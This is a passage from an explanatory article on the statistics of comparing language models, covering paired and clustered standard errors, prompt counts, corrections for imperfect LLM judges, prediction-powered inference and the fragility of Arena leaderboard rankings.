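The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for a biased judge or prompts from the wrong users. A lead may also be too small to act on even when the whole interval is above 50%. A developer who would switch to A only if its true win rate were at least 55% can't yet decide, because it could be 53%.

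### Two models and one baseline

When an evaluator compares each model with a baseline, the two win rates come from separate verdicts, and the evaluator has to allow for the prompts they share. Say A beats the baseline on 232 of 400 prompts (58%) and B beats it on 208 (52%), with no ties. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

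√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = 3.5 points

The interval for A's six-point advantage would then run from −1 to 13, which leaves open that B is better.

But the results aren't independent. The baseline answers some prompts badly, and both models tend to win on those. Suppose both beat it on 170 prompts and both lose on 130, while A alone wins on 62 and B alone on 38. The 300 prompts on which the models had the same result cancel out. A paired analysis gives each prompt a score of 1, 0 or −1 for the difference between the models and takes the standard error of those scores, which is 2.5 points. The interval now runs from 1 to 11, and A is ahead. Miller's general formula is

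paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores, here 0.5. Miller expects r to be positive even for unrelated models and calls the extra precision free, since it needs no new data. It does need the result on every prompt, or at least the correlation, and evaluators often publish only the averages.

Tsai and colleagues compared models by their win rates against a shared baseline, GPT-4o, without a paired analysis. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, their trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a plain win rate of 48.3%, and the untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama had 39.9%. The standard errors were 1.76 and 1.72 points, and none in the study was above 1.9. If the two results are treated as independent, the 8.4-point difference is 3.4 times its standard error, so the smaller model's lead is clear even without pairing.

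The length-controlled scores were closer, at 45.3% and 41.4%. AlpacaEval reports a standard error of at most 0.26 points for these scores, but this is the error of the regression fit and doesn't measure how the scores would change with different prompts. Tsai and colleagues therefore warn against using it to conclude that the models are more than ten standard errors apart. If the sampling error were about as large as for the plain win rates, the gap of 3.9 points would be only 1.6 standard errors, and chance could explain it.

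An evaluator can estimate the sampling error of a corrected score with a bootstrap. A program draws 805 prompts at random, with replacement, from the original 805, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the regression for both models, records the difference between their scores, and repeats this a thousand times. The standard deviation of these differences is the standard error of the difference. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, but a length-controlled win rate is computed from a regression.

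None of these errors includes variation between training runs. Tsai and colleagues trained each version only once, and changing the learning rate alone moved win rates by 5 to 10 points. A developer choosing between two finished models can ignore this variation, but a developer choosing between two training methods has to train several models with each method.

### Several prompts from one user

The formulas above assume that every prompt is an independent draw. If the 400 prompts came from 40 users with ten each, they hold less information, because someone who likes A's manner in one conversation will probably like it in the next. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of prompts from the same user:

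clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are A's scores on two different prompts from one user, s̄ is A's average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. When A's scores from the same user tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

If each user contributes k prompts, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts from the same user. With ten prompts per user and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the 400 prompts give only as much precision as about 108 independent ones. The standard error rises from 2.3 to 4.5 points and A's interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the same 58% no longer establishes that A is ahead.

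On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, which has fewer questions per passage, it was only 10% larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

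### The number of prompts for a small lead

Before running a test, an evaluator can calculate how many independent prompts it needs. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, with a 5% risk of declaring one when the models are equal. Without ties, the number is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × w(1 − w) / (w − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Lead in rating points | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
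| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 58% | 56 | 300 |
| 65% | 108 | 80 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it. With 2,400 prompts, a result of 52% would only just exclude 50%, and a model whose true win rate is 52% would score below that about half the time. With 400 prompts, a result of 52% has an interval from 47% to 57%. This doesn't show that the models are equal, since model A could be well ahead or slightly behind.

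Collecting more answers per prompt can replace some of the extra prompts, because a model's answers to one prompt vary and averaging several verdicts removes part of that noise. In one of Miller's examples, with right-or-wrong questions of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time at its normal temperature may do so every time at zero, so the evaluator would not be measuring the model as people use it.

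Comparing many models requires a larger lead. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered standard errors to any number of models and tests the method on six, which form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the 15 comparisons were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one comparison would wrongly show a winner at the 5% level. A simple safeguard is to divide the 5% by 15, which raises the required lead from 1.96 to about 2.9 standard errors. Model A's lead of 3.4 standard errors would still pass, but a model chosen as the best of several versions also needs a test on new prompts.

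### Correcting for the judge's errors

If an LLM judge supplied the verdicts, the interval around 58% describes the judge's preferences. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the users' win rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests:

users' win rate = (judge's win rate + q_B − 1) / (q_A + q_B − 1)

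Here q_A is the share of A's real wins that the judge gets right, and q_B is the same share for B. The formula doesn't account for ties, so we exclude them, which makes A's win rate 58.9%. If q_A and q_B are both 80%, A's win rate according to users is (0.589 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6, or about 65%. Including the 40 ties, and assuming users would also call them ties, gives 63%.

The correction makes A's lead larger but no more certain, because it divides both the lead and the standard error by 0.6. The interval goes from 54–64% to 56–73%. Because an imperfect judge shrinks the measured lead, small leads take more prompts to detect. A judge with 80% accuracy turns a true 52% into a measured 51.2%, which takes about 13,600 prompts to detect instead of 4,900.

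A weak judge makes the formula useless. If the judge were right only 55% of the time, the denominator would be 0.1 and A's corrected win rate would be 139%. Real judges are often closer to 55% than to 80%. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with 68% of 39,716 Arena votes. If a judge were 68% accurate whichever model users preferred, the same 58.9% would give A a corrected win rate of 75%, with a standard error of at least seven points.

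The evaluator also has to estimate q_A and q_B from human votes, which adds uncertainty. Suppose users vote on 200 random prompts, choose A on 130 and B on 70, and the judge is right on 80% of each group. When the uncertainty in those rates is included, the interval for the corrected 65% runs from 52% to 77%. The 200 votes alone also give 65%, but with a narrower interval of 58% to 72%, so the evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge.

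Lee and colleagues work out when the formula gives a better estimate than the votes that go into it would give alone. When users are about evenly split between the two models, the judge has to be right at least 85% of the time whichever model users prefer, even if it evaluates an unlimited number of prompts. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

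Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them saves votes, but it is safe only if the rates are the same for the new pair of models. Suppose the judge was right 80% of the time in both directions on an earlier pair, but now recognizes 90% of A's wins and 70% of B's. The old rates still put A's win rate at 65%, while the correct rates put it at 48%, which means users slightly prefer B.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Judges marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as right or wrong. Fiedler measured each judge's quality by the denominator of the formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models on these questions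 put the less accurate model ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model's answers before using one set of error rates for both.

### A few votes and many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference is a way to combine a small set of human votes with a large set of judge verdicts without estimating the two error rates. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, apply it to comparisons of models. For a win rate, the estimate is

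users' win rate on the voted prompts + λ × (judge's win rate on the other prompts − judge's win rate on the voted prompts)

Say users vote on 200 prompts and choose A on 63%. The judge chooses A on 57% of those prompts and on 59% of 4,000 others. The 200 prompts were therefore probably slightly unfavorable to A, and the estimate should be a little above 63%. Setting λ = 1 adds the judge's full 2-point difference, which gives 65%, while λ = 0 ignores the judge and leaves the estimate at 63%. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the votes. For a judge with 80% accuracy it is about 0.55, which gives 64%.

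That choice of λ reduces the standard error from 3.4 points to 2.8, about the same reduction as collecting 300 votes instead of 200. With λ = 1, the error would be 3.2, slightly better than using the votes alone, but if the judge were right 68% of the time, the error would be larger than with the votes alone. Later versions of the method therefore choose λ from the data, and with enough data a useless judge gets a weight near zero.

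Adding a model judge's verdicts to human votes improves precision only modestly in practice. Boyeau and colleagues found that using GPT-4o-mini to judge Arena answers increased the effective number of human votes by 20% to 25%. The actual number of human votes still limits precision, no matter how many verdicts the judge adds.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on three close contests from Arena. Users had chosen Claude Opus 4 over Gemini 2.5 Flash 52.3% of the time, over Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.6% and over Qwen3-235B 45.1%. The researchers repeatedly hid 90% of the votes, leaving 41 to 49 per pair, and tried to recover the full result with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge.

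| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference, λ chosen from the data | 27–30 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 35–44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 76–96 points |

All three kinds of interval contained the true win rate about as often as they should, or more often. Intervals from the judge's verdicts alone were much narrower, but in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair they never contained the true win rate. Even the best method couldn't show which model won here. The ordinary formula gives intervals of about 25 points from 41 to 49 votes without a judge, so these judges added nothing useful.

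Prediction-powered inference also requires the voted prompts to be a random sample of the test prompts. Suppose users split evenly on the voted prompts but prefer A 65% of the time on the rest, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both sets. The judge then picks A 50% of the time on the first set and 59% on the second, so prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 gives an estimate of 59% for the second set. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 65%, because its correction depends only on the judge's error rates, which are the same on both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its wide intervals. An evaluator who can choose which prompts people vote on should draw them at random and use prediction-powered inference.

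Many versions of the method also assume that earlier votes don't influence which votes are collected next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) addresses leaderboards that violate this assumption by choosing each new pair of models based on past results. An evaluator comparing two models violates a similar assumption by checking the interval after every batch and stopping as soon as it excludes 50%. Each check is another opportunity for the interval to exclude 50% by chance, so the evaluator should fix the number of votes beforehand or use a method designed for repeated checks.

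If a new model has no votes yet, the judge's record on older models can still provide an interval. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) does this with 280,737 Arena comparisons of 74 models, each with a human vote and a verdict from Arena's reward model. The differences between votes and verdicts on past models indicate how far off the reward model may be on the next one. This assumes that the new model is like a random draw from the same group as the old ones, which is doubtful for a model trained to score well on that reward model.

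### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing two of the 57,477 votes in an Arena data set was enough to reverse the order of the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4.

They found the two votes by estimating how much each vote affected the gap between the leading models' Bradley–Terry scores. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly, so the reversal is certain, although the search can miss other small sets of votes that would have the same effect. Both votes were losses by one of the GPT-4 models to much weaker opponents, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley–Terry formula gives such a loss a very low probability, so it lowers a strong model's score more than a loss to a close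 rival does.

Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, says in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that such voters may have misclicked or not paid attention. She argues that a few votes like these shouldn't determine which model ranks first. But the researchers chose the two votes because removing them would affect the ranking most. When they instead removed votes at random, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials with 1% of the votes removed (about 575), and in 97 of 100 with 0.1% removed.

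The result shows that the two models were practically tied. Arena allows for such ties by letting models with overlapping confidence intervals share a rank. Even so, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place. When two intervals barely overlap or barely miss, a few votes can change the ranking.

In a direct comparison, every verdict counts equally, so the evaluator can easily see how many would have to be removed to erase the lead. Model A won 212 times and lost 148, so a tie would require removing 64 of its wins, or 16% of the 400 prompts. A result of 201 to 199 would be as fragile as the top of Arena's ranking, but the evaluator could already see that from the win rate of 50.3% and its interval of about 45% to 55%.

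The percentage of votes removed can also make a lead in a large data set look more fragile than it is. In a direct test without ties, a lead that only just reaches significance disappears after removing about 1.96 × √n wins. That is 39 of 400 votes (10%) but 470 of 57,477 (0.8%), so a statistically sound lead can depend on fewer than 1% of the votes.

For two models, a more useful check is to remove one user at a time and see whether the lead holds. If one user supplied 70 of A's 212 wins and none of its losses, A would trail 142 to 148 without that user, and the evaluator would need more users before declaring a winner.
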